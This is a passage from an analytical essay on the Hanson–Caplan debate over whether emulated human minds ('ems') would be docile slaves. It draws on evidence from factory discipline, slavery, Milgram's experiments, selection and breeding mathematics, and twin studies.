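Clark's study measured how much work people accepted, which is not quite the same as obedience. It is still unusually good evidence about reaction norms, because people from the same countries behaved differently in different mills. Hanson says that workers in poor countries often refuse orders out of pride, which he attributes partly to a lack of suitable schooling. Caplan replies that individuals will gladly accept a foreign boss for higher pay, and that voters and politicians are the ones who refuse foreign direction. The behaviour of the immigrants in New England supports Caplan over Hanson on this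 point.

### Schools as training in obedience

Hanson's theory of schooling distinguishes dominance from prestige. People hate to obey someone who has power over them but eagerly copy someone they admire. He suggests that schools exploit this by presenting orders as lessons from admired teachers. Students have several teachers at once, so no single boss seems to benefit from their obedience. They follow unclear instructions, meet deadlines and receive frequent grades, supposedly to help them learn, and are used to all of this by the time they start work.

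In *Status Explains Lots*, on Overcoming Bias, he extends the idea to managers, suggesting that firms hire tall, articulate and well-educated bosses so that workers can tell themselves they are following someone impressive. His evidence about schools is two Twitter polls in which most respondents found their college and high-school teachers more impressive than their supervisors at work. The polls do not show that prestige made anyone more obedient.

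The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis had made a similar argument in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976). They held that schools reproduce workplace relations, with pupils obeying teachers as workers obey managers and working for grades as workers do for pay. In a study they cited of 237 pupils at a New York high school, pupils whose classmates rated them as dependable or punctual got better grades than others with similar test scores, while those rated as creative or independent got worse ones. Bowles and Gintis put more weight on class and power than Hanson does, and their argument does not depend on teachers being prestigious.

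Caplan thinks Hanson's description fits colleges but not the schools most people attend. Young children have a single teacher and no choice of lessons. Their tasks are simple and clear, and American schools try to keep grades private. He also argues that a job prepares people for work better than school does. Vocational education and early jobs raise later earnings at least as much as ordinary schooling, after adjusting for students' academic ability. In his view, schools spread because governments paid for them.

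Some historical evidence supports each side. Thompson quotes eighteenth-century reformers who openly wanted schools to create obedient workers. In 1770 William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses from the age of four, so that they would come to find constant work pleasant. At the Methodist Sunday schools in York, pupils stood, turned and walked to their places on silent signals from the superintendent. This is closer to military drill than to copying an admired teacher, so it fits Bowles and Gintis's account better than Hanson's.

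But England made school compulsory only in 1880, decades after discipline had become normal in textile factories. Clark adds that the immigrants in the New England mills probably had little formal education. Schools may have made discipline easier to accept, but workers could learn it without schooling, and the mills that hired children taught it themselves.

### Slave plantations

In Overcoming Bias' *Self-Control Is Slavery*, Hanson also draws on evidence from slavery. He quotes the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who found that slave farms in the United States produced 28% more than free farms in the South, and 40% more than free farms in the North, from the same amount of labour, land and capital. Foremen, who were often slaves themselves, drove gangs of field hands at a steady pace, like an assembly line. Hanson infers that farmers could have worked this way for thousands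 of years but were too proud to. He thinks schools and mass media later changed human nature enough for free workers to accept what only slaves had accepted before.

Other economists attacked the figures soon after Fogel and Engerman published them in *Time on the Cross* (1974). Gavin Wright pointed out that the figures came from the 1860 census, which covered an exceptionally good year for cotton. Slave plantations grew more cotton than free farms did, so part of their advantage came from what they grew rather than how they worked. Paul David and Peter Temin objected that the calculation compared the market value of crops and did not properly count how long and how hard people worked. If owners forced slaves to work harder, it is misleading to call the extra output efficiency. Fogel and Engerman defended their result, and Fogel later attributed the advantage to gangs on larger plantations,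 which worked more intensely but not for longer hours.

Fogel and Engerman also played down the use of force. They calculated from one planter's diary that each hand was whipped an average of 0.7 times a year. The historian Herbert Gutman showed that the same diary implied a whipping on that plantation every four or five days, often enough for everyone to live in fear of one.

Emancipation is a better test of whether slavery had made people docile. Planters tried to keep the gangs going with paid workers, but freed people largely refused and moved to family plots, which they rented or worked for a share of the crop. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that the hours worked per head by the rural black population fell by 28% to 37%. Hanson may be right that free farmers would not have put up with gang work, but even after generations of forced obedience, freed people would not either once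 they could stop, so their obedience under slavery is evidence of fear rather than docility.

### Obedience in the laboratory

Pay, fear and options usually change together in history, but an experiment can hold them steady. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram paid men in New Haven, Connecticut, to join what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

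Few people had expected this. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment predicted that about one person in a thousand would go to the end. Despite their knowledge of people, they probably didn't account for the pressure of being given the orders in person.

Milgram then varied the setting, usually with 20 or 40 new participants each time.

| Setting | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
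| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant did another task | 93% |
| The victim was in another room and banged on the wall | 65% |
| The study took place in an ordinary office, with no apparent link to Yale | 48% |
| The victim was in the same room | 40% |
| The experimenter gave his orders by telephone | 21% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on | 10% |
| Participants chose the voltage themselves | 3% |
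| Two experimenters gave contradictory orders | 0% |

The participants came from the same area and could keep their payment whatever they did, so differences in character and money don't explain why the rates varied so much. Few of them wanted to hurt anyone, as the 3% shows.

Later researchers could not ethically repeat the whole procedure. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out, and 70% of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. That difference could be due to chance. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people in Poland pressed all ten buttons on a machine with fewer buttons than Milgram's. These results suggest people had not become much less obedient in half a century, at least up to the point where the researchers stopped.

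Gina Perry and colleagues have questioned Milgram's original results. Only 56% of his participants said afterwards that they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and those who believed it were more likely to refuse. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going. The 65% obedience rate therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly give a stranger painful shocks when told to. The differences in obedience between settings are harder to dismiss, although disbelief may have been more common in some settings than in others.

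People's responses to differently worded orders support Hanson's distinction between dominance and prestige better than his polls do. In Burger's study, nobody continued after hearing the last of the four phrases, which told participants that they had no other choice. Because only the most reluctant participants heard that phrase, Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Megan Birney tested the phrases separately in 2014, using an unpleasant online task instead of shocks. People persisted longest when told that the experiment required them to continue, and gave up soonest when told that they had no choice. Haslam and Reicher conclude that Milgram's participants were helping with science, which they admired, rather than simply submitting to a man in a lab coat.

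An experiment of this kind lasts about an hour, so it cannot show whether people would keep obeying for years, after they had time to think, complain to each other and look for another job.

### What malleability means for ems

If circumstances can change people's obedience this much, very obedient ems are easier to imagine. A firm could choose who gives the orders and how, what the ems know about the results of their work, and whether they ever meet a colleague who refuses. No mill owner had that much control over his workers' surroundings. With it, a firm might not need to edit the ems' minds or find unusually meek people to copy. The fact that so many people put up with factories also counts against the claim that humans would never put up with such a life.

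The same evidence makes present-day workers a weaker guide to ems. As with working hours, what people accept in one economy may not show what they would accept in another, so a forecast based on surveys of today's office workers could overestimate or underestimate how obedient ems would be. Hanson can cite history to show that large changes are possible, but he cannot then assume that ems would feel about their bosses as workers today feel about theirs.

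Obedience can also fall quickly. Freed slaves left the gangs within a few years, and most of Milgram's participants defied the experimenter after seeing two other people refuse. Hanson himself notes that people in rich countries have spent much of their wealth on avoiding regimentation outside work, by choosing their own food, clothes and homes. That is hard to explain if industry has made them docile in general. It suggests that they still dislike taking orders and accept them at work because of what they get in return.

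The forecast therefore depends on why deference changed. If schools and early jobs made people docile, ems copied from modern adults would be docile too, whatever their new circumstances. If people mostly defer because of pay, fear and a lack of alternatives, ems would defer only as long as their own economy gave them similar reasons to. The cases of the immigrants in New England and the freed slaves both suggest that circumstances matter, while Thompson's three generations and the children in Galbi's mills allow for some effect of habit. A forecaster would then learn more from asking whether an em could change employers, or join others in refusing an order, than from asking how proud its human original was.

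## How far selection and copying can move a population

Unlike a mill owner, an em firm could fill its whole workforce with copies of one worker it liked. In 2016 Caplan and Hanson argued for months on their blogs about which worker a firm would choose. Both expected competition to favour the most productive arrangement. Caplan thought this would mean docile slaves, while Hanson expected workers closer to today's best professionals.

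### Caplan's argument for docile slaves

In his review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, Caplan asked why firms would not copy humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. He also asked why firms would not threaten ems with pain. Hanson had written that employers hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it does little to motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan argued that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, which an enslaved em could not do.

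Caplan set out the whole argument in July 2016:

1. Most people will not see ems as human, so the law will not protect them.
2. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers they will follow their own interests, and slavery will be an option.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much each one can do. This matters even less if employers can choose docile people to begin with.
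4. With ems, employers would know. A firm could run a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and record what they achieved. It could then demand as much from every other copy and torture those that fell short.
5. Humans would stay in control, because kindness would cost more as the em economy grew, and docile ems would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Caplan said that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", whereas Hanson had summarised him as saying that all of them would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan did not find this alarming, since he doubts that ems would be conscious. On Econlib he had argued that humans would be much safer with docile ems than with ordinary ones. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of turning on humanity, and a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance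 that at least one would do so that year would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

Caplan also uses the third step to explain why slave owners in the past often offered rewards as well as punishments. In a reply to Hanson, he argued that owners could not tell what each slave was capable of. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of his slaves. Copies of one person would have almost the same ability, so if one copy met a quota, the owner would know that the others could meet it too.

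Tests on copies might tell a firm less than Caplan assumes. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that such tests are useful only if tasks stay much the same for a long time. Ems would think so fast that a human owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time. The owner would need em managers to do the checking, and somebody would have to motivate the managers. An em that knew about the tests would have a reason to hold back, since a good result would become the quota for all its copies. Factory workers on piece rates have similarly often worked slowly because they feared their employer would cut the rate if they earned too much. A firm could threaten each tested copy with deletion, but this would show how hard the em could work in an emergency, not what it could keep up for years.

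Caplan's main evidence that terror can motivate skilled people is the Soviet nuclear programme. Its leading scientists could not leave, feared execution if they failed, and soon built Stalin a bomb. Hanson had objected that slaves in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for their productivity. Caplan agreed about the labour camps, but said their main purpose was to crush enemies, not to produce.

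The Soviet bomb is a poor test of terror, because the scientists had other reasons to work hard. Many wanted to end the American monopoly, and the state rewarded success with money, houses and honours. They also had details of an American design, supplied by spies. Scientists in the United States, who could resign, had built the first bomb in about three years, while the Soviet crash programme took four. The sharashkas, prison laboratories for Soviet scientists and engineers, come closer to Caplan's scenario. In one, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his fellow prisoners designed a successful bomber. These cases show that people who cannot quit can do complex work, but not that they do it better than free people would have.

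### Hanson's argument from productive workers and from slavery

In his first reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that some ems might be slaves but saw no good reason to expect most would be. He reads the research on motivation as showing that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical work. Employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other motives. He thought the best model for ems was the few hundred most productive people in the world, who do not work out of fear. Caplan answered that the research covers workers who are free to quit. He thinks torture would make those few hundred people more productive if they could not quit.

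The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had also predicted that ems would end up as drugged cogs that thought only about their current task. Hanson argued in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such workers would not be the most productive. People who take breaks get more done, and the benefit does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who build relationships and pay attention to office politics often do better than those who only do their tasks. The point about politics is weaker, because someone can win at office politics without producing more for the firm.

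Caplan had told Hanson to read the literature on slavery, so he did, and summarised it in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*. He treats slavery as ownership of another person's pain, actions and income, and describes four ways of arranging these rights:

- **Full control.** The owner dictates what the slave does and threatens pain, as on galleys, in mines and in cotton fields.
- **Mixed control.** The slave decides many details, seldom suffers pain and keeps some of the earnings. Owners used this for domestic servants, for slaves who could easily escape or commit sabotage, and for complex jobs.
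- **Debt.** The slave owes a fixed sum or a share of income but mostly chooses where to live and work.
- **Ransom.** The owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates.

Hanson expects full control to suit some em jobs but not most, because most would be complex. He also sees little point in owning a worker under the milder arrangements, since ordinary employment or debt would achieve much the same without making the worker less motivated.

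Robin Hanson added that slaves had usually been a minority, about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected the American figure, noting that slaves made up a quarter of the population in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why Southern owners did not turn slaves into debtors, but the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed slave purchases. That leaves Hanson's preferred explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

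How common slavery was in the past is a weak guide to how common it would be among ems. Owners got most of their slaves through war, and slave populations usually shrank without new captives. Hanson concedes that this limit would disappear, because an owner who enslaved one productive em could fill every suitable job with copies of it. His case therefore depends on most em jobs being complex and on slavery making people worse at complex jobs.

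A reader of *The Future of Slavery* added an argument based on the work of the economist Evsey Domar, who held that slavery is profitable where free labour is scarce and expensive. An owner gains the difference between what a slave produces and what it costs to keep the slave alive. If competition pushed the wages of free ems down almost to their running costs, this gain might be smaller than the cost of monitoring. The argument is strong for the worst-paid ems, but Hanson allows for wages of up to about four times the running cost. At that wage, an owner who could keep three-quarters of what an em earned would have good reason to enslave it.

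Hanson found no data on how docility affected the value of slaves. Records of slave sales in the South show that buyers paid more for men, for artisans, and for slaves whose sellers guaranteed they would not run away. He concluded that neither slave buyers nor modern employers put much emphasis on docility. But the higher price for slaves sold with that guarantee suggests that buyers valued something close to docility.

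### Caplan's audit of five pages

The two men also disagreed about how much of Hanson's book depends on docility. In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how his forecasts compared with those other social science professors would have made. Caplan answered on Econlib that he would put Hanson at the 99th percentile or higher for the number of forecasts but only at the 20th for accuracy. He thought the whole analysis depended on whom firms emulated, and that if they copied robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90% of the details were wrong. Hanson could not see why docility would affect, say, how traffic congestion limits the size of em cities, and he challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

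Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He went through them quote by quote in *Hanson's Predictions*, a post on his blog Bet On It. He agreed, for example, that firms could copy whole productive teams and use them to displace rivals. But he rejected most claims that ems would have lives of their own. Hanson had suggested that ems, who never catch colds, might claim temporary mental illness to get out of social obligations. Caplan replied that robot-like ems would not make excuses for anything. He ended by lowering his estimate to "80% wrong".

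In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson made his own count of Caplan's verdicts on the 23 quotes. He excluded two that he thought Caplan had misread, one where they disagreed only about a word, and one that Caplan had not been able to judge. Caplan accepted 7 of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, so Hanson was wrong on 63% of them by Caplan's standard. Six of the rejections depended on ems being robot-like. Hanson calculated that without that premise he would be wrong on only 31%.

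The 31% counts all six of those claims as correct once the premise is gone. Leaving them out gives 6 wrong out of 13, or 46%. The sample is also so small that, even if the quotes had been chosen at random from the book, 12 wrong out of 19 would be compatible with an overall rate between about 38% and 84%. And the audit measures how often Caplan disagrees with Hanson, which may differ from how often Hanson is wrong.

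Caplan meant "robot-like" quite literally. His ems would not form groups of their own, would own nothing and would be upset only by doing a bad job for their human creators. Hanson asked him to name any workers he knew who fitted that description.

### The most docile person in ten billion

Caplan thinks owners would pay for docile ems because docility saves them the cost of terrorising their slaves. On Econlib he pointed out that American slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile. Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, that owners would put docility above everything else only if rebellions were frequent and costly, and then free workers would be better value. He added that owners who avoided rebellions by choosing extremely docile ems would lose creativity and initiative, so free workers would again be better value.

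In a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson pointed out that a few actors, musicians, athletes and writers already supply the whole world. The industries that employ them can choose from nearly everyone alive, yet the people they choose are not especially docile, because other qualities matter more. This is decent evidence that talent can outweigh docility, since difficult stars cost producers money and still get hired. But stars are free to leave, and a slave owner might value docility more than a film studio does.

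How much talent a firm would have to give up for docility depends partly on how rarely the two occur together. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Gwern works out how far above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies on average. For ten billion people, somewhat more than are alive today, the answer is 6.45 standard deviations. It grows very slowly with the number of people, from about 5.3 for ten million, and never exceeds √(2 ln *n*), which is 6.8 for ten billion.

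Suppose a firm copies the most productive person alive and pays no attention to docility. Let *S* be how far that person's productivity lies above the mean, in standard deviations, and let *r* be the correlation between productivity and docility. If the two traits follow a joint normal distribution, then on average:

docility = *r* × *S*

With *r* = 0.2, this gives 0.2 × 6.45, or about 1.3 standard deviations. The em would be more docile than about 90% of people. That is unusual but not robot-like, since one person in ten is at least as docile. With *r* = −0.2, it would be less docile than about 90% of people. These are averages, and such a weak correlation is a poor predictor of any one person's docility. If firms copied the 1,000 most productive people and *r* was 0.2, about one in seven of them would be less docile than the average human.

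Nobody has measured *r* for jobs like those Hanson imagines, so 0.2 is only an illustration. For comparison, conscientiousness correlates with job performance at roughly 0.2, and it predicts performance better than other broad personality traits do. Hanson found that psychologists group docility with submissiveness and dependence under "passivity". Passive people tend to be more neurotic, which usually makes workers less productive, and more agreeable, which may make them more productive. The true value of *r* could be close to zero or negative.

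If the firm looked only for docility, it would get 6.45 standard deviations of docility and, at *r* = 0.2, only 1.3 of productivity. A sensible firm would want some of each. Suppose it gives every candidate a score of productivity plus *w* times docility, where *w* is how many standard deviations of productivity it would sacrifice for one of docility. On average, the person with the highest score would have:

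productivity = 6.45 × (1 + *wr*) / √(1 + *w*² + 2*wr*)

docility = 6.45 × (*w* + *r*) / √(1 + *w*² + 2*wr*)

| What the firm wants (*r* = 0.2) | Productivity of the person chosen | Docility of the person chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity only (*w* = 0) | 6.45 | 1.3 |
| Some docility (*w* = 0.25) | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| More docility (*w* = 0.5) | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Both equally (*w* = 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Docility only | 1.3 | 6.45 |

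A firm choosing from ten billion candidates could get a worker more docile than 99.6% of people by giving up less than 0.2 standard deviations of productivity. Hanson's dilemma is therefore less of a problem for Caplan than it seems, since the firm can find someone who is both brilliant and very obliging. But raising docility from 2.7 to 5.0 standard deviations above the mean would lower productivity by another 1.3 standard deviations, and a rival that cared less about obedience could hire the more productive worker.

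A firm also gets less of each trait when it selects for more of them. If it gives equal weight to *k* unrelated traits, the person it chooses will average 6.45 / √*k* standard deviations above the mean on each. That is 4.6 for two traits and 2.0 for ten. A firm that also wanted stamina, honesty, tact and several kinds of skill could therefore select much less strongly for docility.

### Tails, tests and volunteers

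These numbers depend on the bell curve holding far beyond the range where anyone has checked it. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* notes that human height follows a normal distribution only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean. Beyond that, the tallest and shortest people are more extreme than the curve predicts. Other traits, such as hours worked, have a ceiling. If men's working weeks average 45 hours with a standard deviation of 10, as in some small-scale societies, the curve predicts that the hardest worker in ten billion works about 110 hours a week, which is nearly every waking hour. Nobody knows how someone six standard deviations above the mean in docility would behave, or whether a personality test could detect such extreme docility.

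Firms also have to find these people using imperfect tests. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with true productivity, the top scorer will average only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in true productivity. The expected gain in docility at *r* = 0.2 then falls from 1.3 to about 0.6 standard deviations.

Caplan's few dozen copies would help here, because luck averages out. If one trial of one copy correlates at 0.5 with true productivity, the average over 36 copies will correlate at about 0.96, as long as the copies' errors are independent. But averaging cannot correct an error that affects every copy, such as the bias from a test that rewards short bursts of speed. And a firm can run copies only of people it has already scanned. It could very reliably find the best of 1,000 scanned people, but that person would on average be only about 3.2 standard deviations above the group's mean. The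 firm would still need ordinary tests and career records to choose which 1,000 people to scan.

Firms would also need volunteers. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first ems would come from well-paid people who agreed to this in a world that forbade slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that either the people scanned see ems as human and expect them to be treated decently, or they are killed against their will. This is a difficulty for Caplan, whose argument starts from the claim that most people will not see ems as human. Someone who thought of her em as a machine would be unlikely to give up her life to create it, unless she was dying anyway or wanted money for her family. Firms would have to choose from people with unusual beliefs, which might make them more or less docile than everybody else.

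### Copying compared with breeding

Caplan compares ems to farm animals bred for docility. Breeding changes a population in a different way from copying. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives the standard formula, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the population they came from. *R* is how far their offspring's average exceeds that same population average. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation that comes from genes whose effects add up and pass from parent to child.

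Plant breeders in Illinois have selected corn for its oil content since 1896. In 1897 the average was 4.78%. The 24 plants they chose as parents averaged 5.2%, and the offspring of those plants averaged 5.1%. The parents were therefore 0.42 percentage points above the original average (*S*) and the offspring were 0.32 points above it (*R*), which gives a heritability of 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76. The offspring did not inherit the rest of the parents' advantage, which came from things such as better soil.

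An em copy would have a trait as strongly as the original, because it would keep the effects of her upbringing, training and habits as well as those of her genes. The response to selection, *R*, would therefore equal the selection differential, *S*. If docility had a heritability of 0.4, two parents who were both 6.45 standard deviations above the mean would have children averaging 2.6 above it, while em copies of the parents would be at 6.45.

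But copying can make this jump only once. Once a firm has copied the most docile person alive, further copying only produces more of the same person. Breeding can keep moving the average, because sexual reproduction keeps combining genes in new ways, and some offspring inherit more of the useful variants than any of their ancestors had. If heritability and selection stay constant, the average moves by *nh*²*S* in *n* generations. With a heritability of 0.4, and only the most docile fifth of each generation having children, the average would move by about 0.56 standard deviations a generation. After twelve generations, the average person would be more docile than the most docile of the original ten billion. The Illinois corn has gone far past its starting range, rising from 4.7% oil in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004.

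Predictions over many generations are much less reliable than predictions over one. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter by the geneticists Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch, explains that selection changes how common each gene variant is, and therefore how closely offspring resemble their parents.

The best-known case of breeding for docility is a Russian experiment with silver foxes, which Dmitry Belyaev began near Novosibirsk in 1959. In each generation he bred only from the foxes least afraid of people. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported that 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth belonged to a tame "elite" that whined for attention and licked their handlers like dogs. The first foxes came from fur farms and were not fully wild, so earlier breeding had probably made them somewhat tamer already. Even so, behaviour that had been very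 rare became common in the experimental population.

A firm that only chose and copied people could not do this. It would have to edit minds, spend centuries breeding people to scan, or rely on experience to change the ems it had. Copies of one em would diverge slightly as they worked, and after a year the firm could copy the most obedient one and repeat the process. Each copy would keep the habits its predecessor had learned, whereas animals do not pass on their training to their young. But these changes would have to lie within one person's reaction norm, and nobody knows how far that extends.

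Without such methods, every em would be a copy of somebody who has lived. In the transport formula, selection changes how common each type is but not how each type responds. Even the most docile person has presumably had friends, opinions and bad moods, and a faithful copy of her would have them too. Selection could produce the obedient workforce that Caplan predicts, but not the ems without personalities that he assumed when he marked Hanson's pages wrong.

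### What would settle the dispute

Hanson thought the main issue was whether docile slaves would outcompete free workers if nobody had moral objections. Caplan believed that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would as free workers, and that sympathy is the main thing holding owners back. He thought people would feel less sympathy for ems than for animals, and would treat them more like characters in a video game.

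Econlib reported a public debate in October 2016, and the debaters each proposed a bet the following year. Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias cites a survey published in *Science* in 2007, in which 2,400 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog and a robot. A single factor, which the researchers called "experience", explained 88% of the variation in the mental capacities people attributed to the characters. It covered pain, fear, joy, personality and consciousness, and it correlated at 0.85 with wanting to protect a character from harm. Hanson thought the robot scored low because people did not believe it could feel pain or desire. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that people would rate characters like the robots in *Westworld* as creatures they should avoid hurting.

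Caplan declined on Econlib, saying that answers to such a survey would not predict behaviour, just as most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered to bet that no country with more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend its constitutional ban on slavery to AIs. This would be better evidence than a survey, because laws restrict what employers can do. Caplan would have happily bet over a century but saw no convenient way to arrange it. He proposed instead that Hanson pay him immediately, and that he would owe Hanson if either change happened while both men were alive. He was willing to offer better odds because this left fairly little time for such laws to appear.

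Neither bet would show whether docile slaves are more productive, but an ordinary labour market could provide some evidence. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates let migrant workers change employers at the end of a contract without their old employer's permission. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that this raised the earnings of workers already there by about 10%. Caplan is therefore right that the ability to leave affects who gets the money. Testing his claim about output would require comparing how much people produce in the same complex job with and without the freedom to quit. Researchers might be able to do this with prison and civilian laboratories if good records survive.

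Anyone testing Caplan's forecast would also need to measure docility separately from obedience. If the most productive engineers or managers were much more docile than their colleagues, even when they could easily find other jobs, the forecast would become more plausible. If docility and productivity were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, firms would have docile ems only if they decided that obedience was worth some loss of talent.

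## Situations no human has faced

Even a faithful, unedited em would face situations that no human has faced. Employment records could show how docile the most productive engineers are, for example, but not how one of them would behave in an office full of her own copies. Most of these situations still resemble something in human life, so a forecaster can start from the nearest human case and ask how the new situation differs.

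### Working beside copies of oneself

Identical twins are the closest humans come to being copies of each other. They share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If being alike makes people cooperate, identical twins should do better than fraternal twins in games that tempt players to exploit each other.

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Identical twins cooperated more often, and more continuously, than fraternal twins.

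Experiments with children give more mixed results. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, watched 55 pairs of twins in Singapore, aged seven to nine, pull on an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns at winning, the fraternal pairs competed more, but when every success rewarded both twins, the identical pairs competed much more, because they quarrelled over which end each would use. Loh and Elliott suggest that identical twins may not have settled which of them is dominant. Copies of a digital mind would be even more evenly matched, so a team of copies might waste time on the same sort of quarrel. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports a test in which 883 six-year-old twins worked either for themselves or for their twin. Identical twins did no more for each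 other than fraternal twins did.

Adult twins say they are devoted to each other, and whether they are identical or fraternal makes little difference. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, interviewed 1,443 twins in Spain by telephone. On a scale from 0 to 10, identical twins rated their willingness to die for their twin at 7.91 on average, and same-sex fraternal twins at 7.44. The difference between women and men was more than twice as large. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to fight for each other. In the first study in *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism* (Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues, 2017), identical twins scored 7.97 out of 10 for feeling at one with their twin, and fraternal twins overall scored 7.01. But same-sex fraternal twins scored 7.76, so most of that gap comes from brother-sister pairs.

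Identical twins who grew up in different homes often feel close, which suggests that their closeness doesn't come only from families treating them alike. In *Twins Reared Together and Apart*, Segal (2017) reports that about 80% of these twins felt closer to each other, or more familiar, than best friends, compared with about 60% of fraternal twins raised apart. Only 20% to 30% felt this way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. Segal thinks that noticing their similarity draws twins together. If so, copies would probably like each other, though the experiments give little reason to expect them to stop competing.

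Twins may be a better guide to how well copies would coordinate. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, identical twins aged 7 to 13 more often agreed on answers without discussion than fraternal twins or unrelated siblings of the same age did. Copies should find this easier still, because two copies of an em would have the same memories, loyalties and plans at the moment of copying. Identical twins' personality scores correlate at only about 0.5, whether or not the twins grew up together.

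Copies of a digital mind would begin to diverge once their experiences differed. Segal describes identical twins, Jack and Oskar, whose parents separated when the twins were six months old. Jack grew up Jewish in Trinidad, while Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany and took part in the Hitler Youth. When they first met, at the age of 20, the meeting was so cold that neither planned to see the other again. Years later, each realised that he would have held the other's views if they had swapped places. Copies who had spent years working for rival firms might also be cold towards each other when they met.

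Fresh copies would also have a reason to cooperate that applies only weakly to twins. If two copies face the same choice with the same information, they will almost certainly choose alike, so an em that defects can expect its copy to defect too. Suppose the copy makes the same choice with probability *p*. With the payoffs above, an em's expected score is 3*p* if it cooperates and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) if it defects. Cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because neither em's choice causes the other's, and defecting earns one or two points more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. A faithful em would presumably follow whichever argument its original accepted.

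### Groups whose members accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of an emulated brain could cooperate far more closely than any twins. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Such a group could replace tired workers with fresh copies, or train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. It could also delete each worker before experience changed its loyalties. If wages were close to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in output would let the group outbid emulations that wanted to stay alive.

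Shulman extends the argument to war. Suppose either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see that loss as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat it as routine because it could replace the dead by copying the survivors.

Members might accept deletion because they believe they would survive it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third thought that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. In a 2020 repeat, about 40% thought that the person dies and 35% that the person survives. Shulman notes that the question concerns a person's successor, whereas a deleted em may leave behind only copies that branched off earlier. Others might believe that deletion is death and accept it for a cause,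 as a soldier does.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, probably because shared values are hard to maintain when each part has to adapt to its own circumstances. A group that kept one central em and ran only brief copies of it would learn slowly, since there may be no way to merge what the copies had learned. Hanson also thinks evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so pushing them further would reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. He expects contracts and property rights to provide most of the benefits more efficiently. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it no longer earned enough to cover its running costs.

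The twin studies support Hanson's view, because even people who are very alike often put themselves first. But Shulman's argument needs only a few people who would accept deletion and whose copies would then outcompete everyone else's. Such people may exist, since soldiers have thrown themselves on grenades to save their friends. However, a soldier does this once, in an emergency, for people who will remember it. There is no human evidence that anyone would routinely sacrifice themselves to free up a computer.

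### Copies that last an hour

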